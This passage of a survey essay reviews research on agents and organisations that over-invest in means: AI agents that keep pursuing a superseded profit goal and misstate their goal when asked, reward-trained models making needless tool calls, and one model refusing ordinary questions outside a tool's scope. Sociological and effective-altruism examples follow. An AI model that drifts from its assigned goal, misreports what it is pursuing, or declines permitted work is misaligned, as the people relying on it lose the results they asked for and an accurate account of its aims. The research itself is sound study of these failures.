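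Unclear instructions explain part of this. In a related test, Menon and colleagues removed the sentence about existing investments from the instructions. GPT-5-mini then often fell short of the profit goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini, though it followed the goal consistently with the sentence included. Most other models did about equally well or slightly better with the sentence, so ambiguity can only be a small part of the cause for them.

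The agents recovered more easily in a simulated emergency room, where they had to order the queue by medical need for 30 steps and then put insured patients first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that this was because the task was simpler, the text was shorter or the models favoured one of the goals. It may also have helped that the instructions gave the exact hour of the switch, and that patients leave a queue when doctors see them, whereas an unwanted share stays in the portfolio until somebody sells it.

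### Habit or a new final goal

Arike and colleagues present goal switching as a way to look for early signs of intrinsification, the change from an instrumental goal to a final one, but their results fit the persistence of habit better. An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake would keep buying profitable shares, but the most common failure was to buy the right shares and keep the wrong ones. The newer models also drifted when a different model had carried out the preceding phase, so they had never pursued the means themselves. Finally, a final goal should survive the loss of the record of earlier activity, but deleting that record removed most signs of the agents' attachment to profit.

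The agents' own statements are the best evidence that their goals changed. When Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end what goal it was following, GPT-4o mini named profit in most of its runs under outside pressure. In one of Menon's runs, Qwen3-235B took over from GPT-4o mini and wrote that emissions were already below the target and that it would keep reducing them. An agent whose goal had changed would be expected to make such statements, but a model also produces them by continuing the text it is given, which here was full of reasoning in favour of the old goal. Without outside pressure, agents that misstated their goal almost always described a mixture of profit and emissions. In one run, simply being asked about its goal led GPT-4o to list the polluters it should have sold, which suggests that it had neglected its goal rather than replaced it.

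The design also limits what either study could find. The agents received both goals in the same instructions, with an order to ignore the final one for the time being, so they did not work out for themselves that profit would help them cut emissions. An agent that pursues profit for too long may therefore still be following an order that has expired. The model's weights never changed, so a change in its values could not outlast the context. Mill's miser became attached to money over years, and the corresponding process in a language model would be further training.

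A more direct test would let an agent choose a means during training, make that means useless, and then restart the agent with no record of its earlier actions. If the agent still gave up some of its final goal to keep acquiring the means, it could not be repeating a pattern from that record.

For someone who relies on such an agent, forgetting to sell is as harmful as making an unwanted purchase. The experiments suggest two simple precautions: specifying what should happen to whatever the earlier phase produced, and starting a new record when the goal changes. Menon and colleagues also advise developers to monitor what one agent passes on to the next.

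Neither study let the agent decide how long to pursue the means, so neither can show whether it would have prepared too long. Agents do make that choice when they decide how much to think and how often to use a tool.

### Thinking in place of acting

Russell and Wefald's rule tells an agent to stop thinking when further thought would do more harm than good. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents that seem to break this rule when they repair software. They define *overthinking* as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use external feedback. A programmer who suspects a bug can reason about it for an hour or run the test. An agent that only reasons builds each conclusion on earlier guesses it never checked.

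Nineteen models tried to fix real bugs from public software projects, taken from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the record of each attempt from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the fix had worked. Four human experts scored 20 of the records, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

The scores cover three kinds of behaviour, only one of which is excessive preparation, so an agent that stops too soon can receive the same score as one that plans for too long. In *analysis paralysis*, the agent writes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them. In *rogue actions*, it issues several dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the first worked. In *premature disengagement*, it gives up or declares success based on its own prediction.

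Models with higher overthinking scores repaired fewer faults. Each additional point on the score was associated with a repair rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason at length, and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. The reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and the others 2.2. These associations do not show that overthinking caused the failures, because a model that finds the task too hard may both plan aimlessly and fail. Consistent with this, the smaller models had higher scores in the two families that Cuadron and colleagues compared by size.

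More useful evidence comes from a single model, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model with a setting for how much it thinks. At low effort it repaired 21.0% of the faults for $400, and at high effort 29.1% for $1,400. Its overthinking score was also slightly lower at high effort, 2.4 against 2.8, so more thinking did not make it more likely to neglect the outside world.

The extra thinking was still not clearly the best use of the money. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at low effort more than once on each fault and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score. Two attempts per fault cost $800 and repaired 27.3% of the faults, and three cost $1,200 and repaired 30.3%. Picking an attempt at random would have repaired about 21%, so choosing by score helped. But three low-effort attempts repaired only 1.2 percentage points more than one high-effort attempt, or about six of the 500 faults,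 which could easily be chance.

Changing how the agent acted had a larger effect. When o1 at high effort could call tools through its built-in format instead of writing commands as ordinary text, it repaired 47.7% of the faults and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. On a separate test of tool use, the same change raised its success rate only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains the improvement. The agent's apparent preference for thinking may be partly due to difficulty with acting.

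### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning can also directly harm performance. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents were told to reason about whether a task needed a tool before doing anything else. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Both models described the tool calls they intended to make but almost never made a valid one.

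That is a failure to act on a plan, and it is weak evidence of whether the reasoning itself was too long. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues studied that question more directly by constructing tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and the Claude models in the study became more distracted by these details the longer they reasoned. Because the researchers built the tasks to produce this effect, their results show that it can happen but not how often it does.

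Reasoning sometimes protects an agent instead. Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its instructions to make emissions the goal for the next ten, without pointing out the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit when it answered directly. When it first reasoned for a few hundred words, it usually noticed the new goal, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

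### Tools that the task does not need

A tool call is a means to an answer, and researchers can check whether it is necessary by taking the tool away and seeing whether the model still answers correctly. *SMART* (2025) reports that two early agent programs, XAgent and AgentGPT, called tools repeatedly on 50 questions that ideally required none.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured both needless tool calls and how much they appeared to reduce accuracy. They had models try each school arithmetic problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for a model that got it right at least half the time and as hard otherwise. The models then tried again with the option of running code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, the newest from late 2025.

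| Model | Easy, no tool | Easy, with tool | Calls per easy question | Hard, no tool | Hard, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 97.6 | 0.56 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 39.4 | 0.70 | 23.2 | 8.9 |

Most models used the tool about as often on easy questions as on hard ones, and most became less accurate on the easy ones. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because Zeng and colleagues appear to have used the same eight attempts to sort the questions by difficulty and to set the baseline. A model that was lucky on a question in those attempts will tend to do worse on it next time, with or without a tool. This effect might explain part of a 2-point drop, but it is too small to explain a drop of 49 points.

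GPT-5.2 lost about 4 points on easy questions, even though it made only one call for every ten of them. If the calls caused the whole loss, they must have turned nearly half of the answers that used them from right to wrong.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found that having a tool available can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't call it. They wrote 500 general-knowledge questions, each close to the subject of some tool but outside its function. Six models, none newer than late 2025, answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when it had access to a weather service, it replied that it could only provide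 weather information.

That model seems to have treated the tool as a description of its job and declined to do anything else, which is not over-investment in the tool. The effect was far from universal, since Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available, even in the 16% of cases where it made a needless call. Each model saw each question only once in each condition, and a Gemini model judged the answers, but neither fact could plausibly explain a 76-point difference. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope brought Flash-Lite's accuracy back up to 64.4%, but it also made some models less likely to use a tool when they needed it. The accuracy lost when a developer adds tools therefore does not measure the harm done by needless calls.

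### How training encourages needless calls

An agent rewarded only for a correct final answer has the same reason to keep calling tools as the paperclip maker had to keep checking. When Zeng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with such a reward, its tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Before the training, it had never needed that many to reach a correct answer.

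They then reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05 for each call. A correct answer earned 1 before this deduction and a wrong one earned −1, so a model with a 90% chance of being right would gain from its first call only if the call raised that chance above about 92.3%. On average over three sets of problems, calls fell by 67%, from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. A larger model made 61% fewer calls and became 0.9 points more accurate. Such penalties can do harm, as the case of the security agent with a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds suggests.

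The models also misjudged when a tool call would help. Qwen3-8B could answer some questions correctly without tools in more than 90% of 1,024 attempts, yet when it had tools it made an average of 2.2 calls on each of these questions. It often made no call on questions it almost always got wrong.

Telling a model to use its tools less only partly corrects this problem. Sun and colleagues built tasks at three levels of difficulty, from sums a model can do without tools to ones it will almost certainly get wrong without a calculator. When they told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the models dropped calls they needed as well as ones they didn't. For a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task.

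Zeng and colleagues attribute the misjudgement to an inaccurate picture of the model's knowledge. Sun and colleagues think the model has the information but does not use it. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. Given one task that required a tool and one that did not, the classifier correctly distinguished them 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It may partly have detected visible signs of difficulty, such as very long numbers, since a classifier can find patterns that the model does not use. But it also did well among tasks of the same difficulty level, where such signs would help it less.

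Both teams found remedies that depend on the task. Zeng and colleagues trained models to prefer correct answers that used few tool calls over answers to the same question that used many. This cut calls by 83% in a model that had used tools heavily and by 23% in Qwen3-8B, and both became slightly more accurate. Sun and colleagues left the model unchanged and used their classifier to write the first sentence of its answer, such as a statement that it could solve the problem without a tool. Calls fell by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7%. Their method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models through an online service usually don't provide.

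### Longer runs

Most of these tasks take a model a few minutes. An agent that works for days has far more opportunity to write plans, tidy its notes and check its work without delivering anything. Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which an agent manages a vending machine over more than 20 million tokens of text. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically. They misread delivery dates, forgot orders or fell into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures of memory and attention do not show that the agents prepared too much. But the simulation also records how much money an agent ends up with, so a researcher could measure how preparation affects earnings by limiting the time some agents spend on planning and records and comparing their earnings with those of agents without a limit.

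The age of the models matters for all of these results. Several of the largest effects come from 2024 models, while the newest models tested, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from late 2025. Over that period, the drift that GPT-4o mini showed under outside pressure disappeared almost entirely from its successors, at least when they worked from their own records. Arike and colleagues had already warned against using their simulation to compare future models, because it was too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Needless tool calls have persisted more, perhaps because developers who reward only correct answers keep training models to make them.

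## Records of organisations, movements and workplaces

Sociologists who study how organisations lose sight of their goals have mostly relied on what those organisations did and what their members said. They can't experiment on a political party or a ministry, whereas a researcher can give a simulated vending business less time for planning and see whether it earns more.

### Parties and officials

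The German sociologist Robert Michels described the process in *Political Parties* (1911). His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which aimed to replace capitalism with socialism. He had once been a member. To win elections and support strikes, the party built up a large membership, newspapers, funds and a full-time staff. The people who ran the party gained knowledge that ordinary members lacked, and they came to depend on it for their income. A general strike might have led the government to dissolve the party and seize its funds. As the party grew, it had more to lose by acting, so its leaders became reluctant to use its strength at all. Michels concluded that the organisation had turned from a means into an end.

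In August 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund the war, and later writers often took the vote as confirmation. But many members supported the war, and some leaders sincerely believed that gradual reform would achieve more than revolution. Observers also cannot tell whether a party is saving its strength for a better moment or no longer intends to use it until that moment comes.

Robert Merton explained in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) how the same thing could happen to a single official. An office that handles thousands of cases needs its staff to act predictably, so it gives them rules. Supervisors cannot watch every case, so the office also tries to make its staff feel strongly about following the rules, and it rewards disciplined conduct with steady promotion and a pension. To be safe, it instils more devotion than the work requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge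 to carry more than the expected load. Officials then become devoted to the rules themselves and stop asking what the rules are for. This does no harm in ordinary cases, because following the rule also serves its purpose. But when a case arises that the rule was not written for, the official applies the rule anyway and defeats its purpose.

Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that he did not qualify because he had left the country to go to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

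On Merton's account, the devotion to rules that causes occasional absurd rulings also makes an office reliable the rest of the time. An office that let its staff judge every case by the purpose of the rules might make fewer mistakes like the one in Balchen's case and many more of other kinds, so one bad ruling does not show that staff are too devoted to the rules. Merton relied on argument and anecdote, and he left open whether offices turn people into sticklers for rules or attract people who already are.

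Peter Blau came closer to measuring goal displacement in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), a study of an American public employment agency. The agency existed to find jobs for unemployed people, but at first its managers counted how many interviews each employee conducted. Interviewers therefore hurried through interviews and put less effort into finding their clients jobs. Counting placements as well improved matters, but it led some interviewers to hide job openings from their colleagues so they could fill them themselves. Of the two sections Blau compared, the one whose members competed harder for placements filled a smaller share of its openings, because an interviewer who hid an opening often had no suitable client for it.

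The agency example is more convincing than Balchen's because Blau could compare the means with the end. But the evidence comes from two small groups that also differed in other ways, including how secure their members felt in their jobs.

### Rewards for steps along the way

Merton's officials come to care about the rules for their own sake. Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay *Lost Purposes* that an organisation can lose sight of its goal even if nobody in it comes to want anything new. He extended his example of the man who drives to the supermarket for chocolate, and imagined a large organisation that handles the trip and pays an employee each time he opens a car door, because that is what it can count. The employee earns the same whether or not the driver reaches the supermarket.

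Yudkowsky argues that organisations reward intermediate events because they "can only reward today what is measurable today", and the final result usually comes too late. Every step between the event and the result gives people another chance to satisfy the measure without producing the result.

Yudkowsky's main example is American schools. Politicians need to look busy before the next election, and officials need progress they can show within the year. The committees that buy textbooks compare them by how many subjects they cover, so publishers put in more than a class can get through. The children would benefit from good lessons, but they have no votes and no money. Yudkowsky cites a survey in the San Francisco Bay Area in which 80% of teachers of the youngest age groups reported spending less than an hour a week on science, and he blames compulsory tests in other subjects. One reader objected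 that even a school that cared only about reading scores would be foolish to drop science, because children understand a text better when they know something about its subject. If so, the schools were also mistaken about how to raise reading scores.

Yudkowsky adds that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they made themselves. However, the people who earned more jokes than they had time to read made this kind of mistake alone.

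Paying for the final result instead also has a problem. A reader of the essay suggested tying teachers' pensions to their pupils' later earnings. Another replied that those earnings depend so heavily on the economy that teachers would find the scheme demoralising. A pupil's career is closer to what matters than a test score, which measures only part of what a school is for. But a test score arrives within months and depends partly on the teacher, whereas a teacher can learn almost nothing from a pupil's career about which lessons worked. An organisation that rewards intermediate steps may therefore have chosen the less harmful of two poor measures.

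Being able to measure profit only partly protects companies from this difficulty. As another reader pointed out, a company that strays too far from making money will notice its profits fall and may eventually close. But profit measures the performance of the whole company, so a manager who wants to reward one engineer still has to find a narrower measure.

### Whether a lost purpose was ever the purpose

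The economist Robin Hanson replied to *Lost Purposes* that an organisation which seems to have lost its purpose may have had a different one all along. Schools, for example, may exist to sort pupils by ability rather than to teach them. A course that students forget after the exam would still have served that purpose by showing employers who could pass it. Others in the discussion suggested that schools exist to look after children while their parents work, or that they serve several purposes.

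A critic answered that schools could surely sort children in fewer years. That weakens the sorting explanation but does not refute it, since a short test might not show employers which people can work steadily for years at something dull.

It is possible to invent a hidden purpose for almost any wasteful activity, so a claim that one exists needs a test. For example, if employers pay graduates for what they have learned, each year of a degree should raise earnings by a similar amount, whereas if they pay for proof that someone could finish, most of the gain should come with the final year. Economists have found a jump in earnings on completion, called the *sheepskin effect*, although people who drop out may differ from those who finish in ways that employers also notice.

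Hanson's reply applies to anyone who works hard on a means but sees few results. The means may have displaced the goal, or the work may serve a purpose that nobody has stated. A later stage may also be unable to keep up, or the results may take longer to arrive. The table gives evidence that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Displacement | People keep adding to the means after it stops being useful, or turn down a cheaper way to reach the end |
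| Bottleneck | Unfinished work piles up at a later stage, and more capacity there raises the final output |
| Delay | Earlier rounds of the same preparation have since produced results |
| Unstated purpose | The activity improves some other result, and people stop when they can get that result more cheaply |

These explanations can overlap, and not all of them imply over-investment. If results are merely delayed, the preparation may have been worthwhile. If a later stage is the bottleneck, further preparation is excessive only if the same resources could have been used to ease the bottleneck or for something else useful. If an activity has an unstated purpose, it may serve that purpose well.

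Blau's interviewers are a clear case of displacement, since they hid openings that their colleagues could have filled. Balchen's officials may have served an unstated purpose, because officials who make no exceptions are also harder to bribe. Michels's party is the hardest to judge, because its leaders could always say that the time had not yet come. Their private letters might show what they would have counted as the right time, and whether they changed their minds whenever it drew near.

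### A website for people who want to get things done

Self-improvement communities are an interesting test because their members already worry about wasting effort. Yudkowsky founded the website Less Wrong in 2009 to help people reason better and achieve their goals. In 2010 Patri Friedman, who ran an organisation trying to found new countries at sea, accused the site of doing the opposite.

Friedman argued in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* that most people can work out fairly easily which tasks matter but struggle to make themselves do them. He thought they needed practice in directing their attention, and that a blog full of entertaining ideas trained them to be distracted instead. He considered the site worse than ordinary entertainment for readers who wanted to become more effective, because they counted their time there as self-improvement and so felt less need to do anything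 harder. Gollwitzer's law students, who did slightly less work after someone had noticed their intentions, may have been in a similar position.

Friedman made an exception for people who read the site in their free time and knew that they were doing so. He also approved of a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky was writing to teach the same ideas, because its readers knew it was entertainment and so it took time away from other stories, not from work. He wanted readers to form groups that met in person, paid a coach and practised particular skills, as people do in martial arts. He admitted that his case was brief and had little evidence, but said this was deliberate because he thought clever people already spent too much time on arguments.

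Many of the replies were about fun. One commenter objected that the most productive people love their work and do not have to force themselves. Friedman answered that he loved his job and still had to push himself through large parts of it. This dispute does not settle much, because whether an activity is enjoyable does not determine whether it is good preparation.

Another commenter pointed out that people had often complained that the site produced no results, and that the complaints hadn't helped. He proposed that members stop saying it would be nice if someone did something unless they planned to do it themselves. Members then voted to divide the site into sections by subject. Asked about it years later, he said they had got a split between a main section and a discussion section, which was not quite what he had wanted.

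Anna Salamon defended the site in *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn’t) help*. She agreed that someone who wants to learn sculpture should get some clay and take a course, because mistakes will soon show in the results. But nobody can try out several retirement plans and keep the best one, or easily see which charity did the most good. People have to rely on reasoning for such questions, and she thought reading could improve it.

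Salamon described a man she called Jim, who had blocked the site on his computer after reading Friedman's post. Jim wanted to improve humanity's future by persuading people of the virtues of free markets. He hoped this would lead to freer markets in poor countries, which would then grow richer and educate more people, some of whom would help secure a good future for everyone. A commenter counted eight steps in the plan and calculated that even if each had an 80% chance of working, the whole plan would have at most a 17% chance. Salamon thought the site could have helped Jim see such problems, and that nothing else in his newly productive life would.

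Jim's case shows why someone might read the site, but not for how long. Salamon thought that reading every comment was probably not worthwhile. She argued that reading is most useful where the world gives little feedback, but there a reader will also find it hard to tell whether the reading has helped or when to stop. *Yes, a blog*, another defence from 2010, says the site's discussions all aim at real decisions, such as whether to start meditating, but a discussion can have that aim without leading anyone to a better decision.

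The following year, Salamon surveyed 70 readers, with 100 paid online workers for comparison, and reported the findings in *Poll results*. She mainly wanted to know whether making decisions deliberately tires people out and leads them to procrastinate, and she found no sign that it does. The readers said they had more trouble with procrastination than most people. They also reported improving more since finding the site than in an equal period before, while the comparison group reported no improvement. But if reading the site helped, readers who had known it longer should have procrastinated less than newer ones, and they did not.

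The survey cannot settle the dispute because it relied on readers' own impressions. Friedman claimed that the site makes people feel they are improving when they are not, and as one commenter pointed out, a reader misled in this way would have reported an improvement.

All four explanations remain possible. Reading may have displaced the goal, as Friedman feared. But his account also suggests a bottleneck, since he thought most readers could work out what to do but struggled to do it. The benefits may be delayed, because a person makes only a few decisions as large as Jim's. Friedman also suspected that many participants had an unstated purpose, the company of like-minded people. An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by blocking the site for a random half of a group of volunteers and recording how they spent the time. If those without it finished more of the work they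 had planned, that would support Friedman's fear. If they turned to other websites, the site had mostly been taking time from other entertainment.

### The meta trap

Effective altruists have had a similar argument about spending money on *meta-work*, which improves or multiplies other work without producing the final result. A donor can buy mosquito nets to protect people from malaria, or she can pay an organisation that persuades others to buy nets. If each dollar she gives the organisation leads others to give several dollars for nets, she protects more people by giving to the organisation.

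Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, warned in 2015 that the movement could carry this reasoning too far and fall into a "meta trap". He described a plan to pay someone to find mentors, who would advise student groups, which would recruit students, who would later earn money and give some of it to charity. He had funded a version of it himself. Such a plan could do a lot of good, but it can fail at any step. If there were five steps and each had an 80% chance of working, the plan would succeed only about a third of the time. To match a direct donation on average, it would have to do more than three times as much good when it succeeded.

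Wildeford also worried that the movement might grow without anyone buying a net. This could happen if student groups tell their recruits that the best thing they can do is start more student groups. He compared this to an imaginary club whose only activity is recruiting more members. He cited the saying, attributed to Lincoln, about sharpening the axe before cutting down a tree, and pointed out that the movement, unlike Lincoln, did not know how many hours it had. He did not think the movement was in this trap yet, and he split his own donations equally between meta-work and direct work.

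In 2016 a coordinator of local groups extended the list of traps. One is that a high average return can hide spending that loses money. An organisation might spend $50,000 on its best project, which raises $900,000 for charity, and another $50,000 on its next idea, which raises $20,000. It could truthfully report raising more than nine dollars for every dollar spent, although the second half of its budget lost money. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income, had reported an average return of 104 to 1, or 6 to 1 on pessimistic assumptions. The coordinator suspected that, on the same pessimistic assumptions, the next dollar it spent might raise less than a dollar.

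Organisations can also count the same success several times. In the coordinator's example, Alice hears about the movement from a local group and then deals with four other organisations. Each of the five spends $1,000 on her, and she goes on to do an extra $2,000 worth of good. Each may be right to think that she would not have done so without its help, and so may report that it doubled its money, even though together they spent $5,000 to achieve $2,000.

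The coordinator also worried that every organisation in the chain would pursue its own measure. A team that supports local groups might judge itself by the number of large groups, so groups would list every vaguely interested student as a member. A group might count pledges and offer free food to get them, and the students who pledged for the food might soon stop giving. The coordinator was not convinced that this was happening on a large scale, and thought most organisations doing meta-work deserved more money than they had.

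Benjamin Todd replied to Wildeford that everyone involved already knew these dangers, and that the useful question was how much meta-work the movement was doing now. He estimated that it took less than 5% of resources and thought the right share was between 10% and 20%. In 2014 donors gave about $40 million on the advice of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, while meta-work received a couple of million. Todd pointed out that Wildeford's equal split would therefore require the movement to expand its meta-work about tenfold. He believed that people overestimated how popular meta-work was because its enthusiasts were the ones who came to meetings and wrote online.

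Todd had a stake in the answer, since he led 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that did meta-work. But another member independently compiled the budgets and found $3.2 million for meta-work and $62 million for direct work, which made meta-work's share about 5%. A further $2.1 million was hard to classify. Todd later estimated that about 6% of some $420 million in 2019 went to work on the movement itself, on reasoning skills and on choosing between causes.

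These figures support Todd on the facts. The movement's spending grew several times over in five years while the share spent on meta-work hardly changed, so the movement had not become the club Wildeford described. But the figures leave out volunteers' time, and a movement's most active people may spend a far larger share of their time on helping it grow than its donors spend of their money. The figures also don't show that 10% to 20% was the right share. Todd argued for expansion partly because many organisations had raised over ten times what they spent, but that ratio is an average, so the next dollar could still have achieved little.

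Another defender of meta-work pointed out that centuries ago most people grew food, while today far more people than before work on better seeds, machines and training for farmers. A society can therefore put a great deal into means and be much better off. But farmers find out every autumn whether the new seeds worked, while a student group may wait decades to learn whether its members kept their pledges.

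Delay is therefore a serious alternative explanation to displacement here. Giving What We Can estimated that its members would give about ten times as much in future as they had given so far. The movement may also be recruiting more people than its projects can use, and friendship may be some members' unstated purpose. A funder could test for displacement by choosing at random which student groups receive a paid mentor, then comparing what members of the mentored and unmentored groups give and do ten years later. If the mentored groups produced more organisers but no more donations or direct work, the result would confirm Wildeford's fear.

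### Code written and software used

Software companies keep much better records than charities, because their tools store every change a programmer makes. AI tools have recently made code much easier to write, so researchers can see whether more code, the means, has led to more useful software, the end.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI tools with similar developers and counted their *commits*, or batches of saved changes. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that projects rose by only 50% and releases, or finished versions, by 30%.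 Each release therefore took more than twice as many commits as before.

Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They favour a bottleneck as the explanation. People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, and AI has not sped up those steps as much. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low and means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If we assume, for illustration, that the two matter equally at the start, doubling the AI's contribution while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and no amount of AI can raise it by more than 26%. If AI were a perfect replacement for human effort, doubling it would raise output by 50%, and adding more AI could raise output without limit.

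Developers who used the tools released more software than before, and an agent's commits may take little of their time, so the smaller rise in releases than in commits does not by itself show over-investment. They would have over-invested if they had spent hours directing agents to write code when they could have released more by testing what they already had. Researchers would need to know how the developers spent their time, as well as what they committed, to tell whether this happened.

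Total app usage could have stayed flat even if the new apps were better, because users have only so many hours and new apps may mostly take users from old ones. Usage figures would also leave out software that people write for themselves and never put in a marketplace.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a single company in more detail. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. Progress would be measured in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the shared code. The company did not limit engineers' use of the tools, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what other firms should expect.

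By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the number of pull requests per engineer had nearly doubled, and He and colleagues count the target as reached. The announcement made little immediate difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, kept rising with experience, and had doubled after about nine months.

A public target gives people an obvious reason to raise the number without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into two. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed faults. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the rise. Larger pull requests are not necessarily more valuable, because an AI tool can easily write more code than a task needs. But the data do not fit the simplest form of displacement, in which engineers split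 up their work to please a manager.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews soon covered more of them than human reviews did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Review had become a bottleneck, and the company seems to have kept work moving partly by checking it less closely. The company had chosen to track the number of merged pull requests, which would not reveal this change.

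Engineers did not have to undo or repair more changes under the lighter checks, which suggests that the checks were not letting more mistakes through. However, the evidence covers only a short period. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose to about 90%, most steeply after November 2025, and the study ended in April 2026. Some faults appear only when another engineer tries to change the code a year later. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper that reviews research on coding tools, describes a study in which an initial gain in speed came with a lasting rise in the complexity of the code. It also cautions that a merged change does not prove that the whole product is reliable.

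Benefits can also take time to appear. He and colleagues point out that the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised their work and taught people new skills. The developers in their study likewise needed months of practice before their output doubled. If software companies change how they review and release code, releases may catch up with commits.

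An unstated purpose is harder to rule out. A company that sells products with AI features may want its engineers to master the technology, whether or not that raises this year's output. Many developers on GitHub write code to learn or for fun, so a project that never leads to a release may still have served its author's purpose.

He and colleagues did not assign the tools at random, and the engineers who adopted them early were already more productive than the rest. The study therefore compared each engineer with his or her earlier record. This comparison makes a real effect likely but leaves its size uncertain. Neither team measured how much the additional software benefited anyone.

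A company could learn more from its own records. If it gave extra reviewers to some teams chosen at random and those teams released more, review was the bottleneck. If it stopped reporting pull request counts for half the teams, and those teams opened fewer pull requests but released as much as before, engineers had been opening the extra ones to meet the target. It could also count how many of this year's new features customers still use in two years, to see whether the benefits were only delayed.
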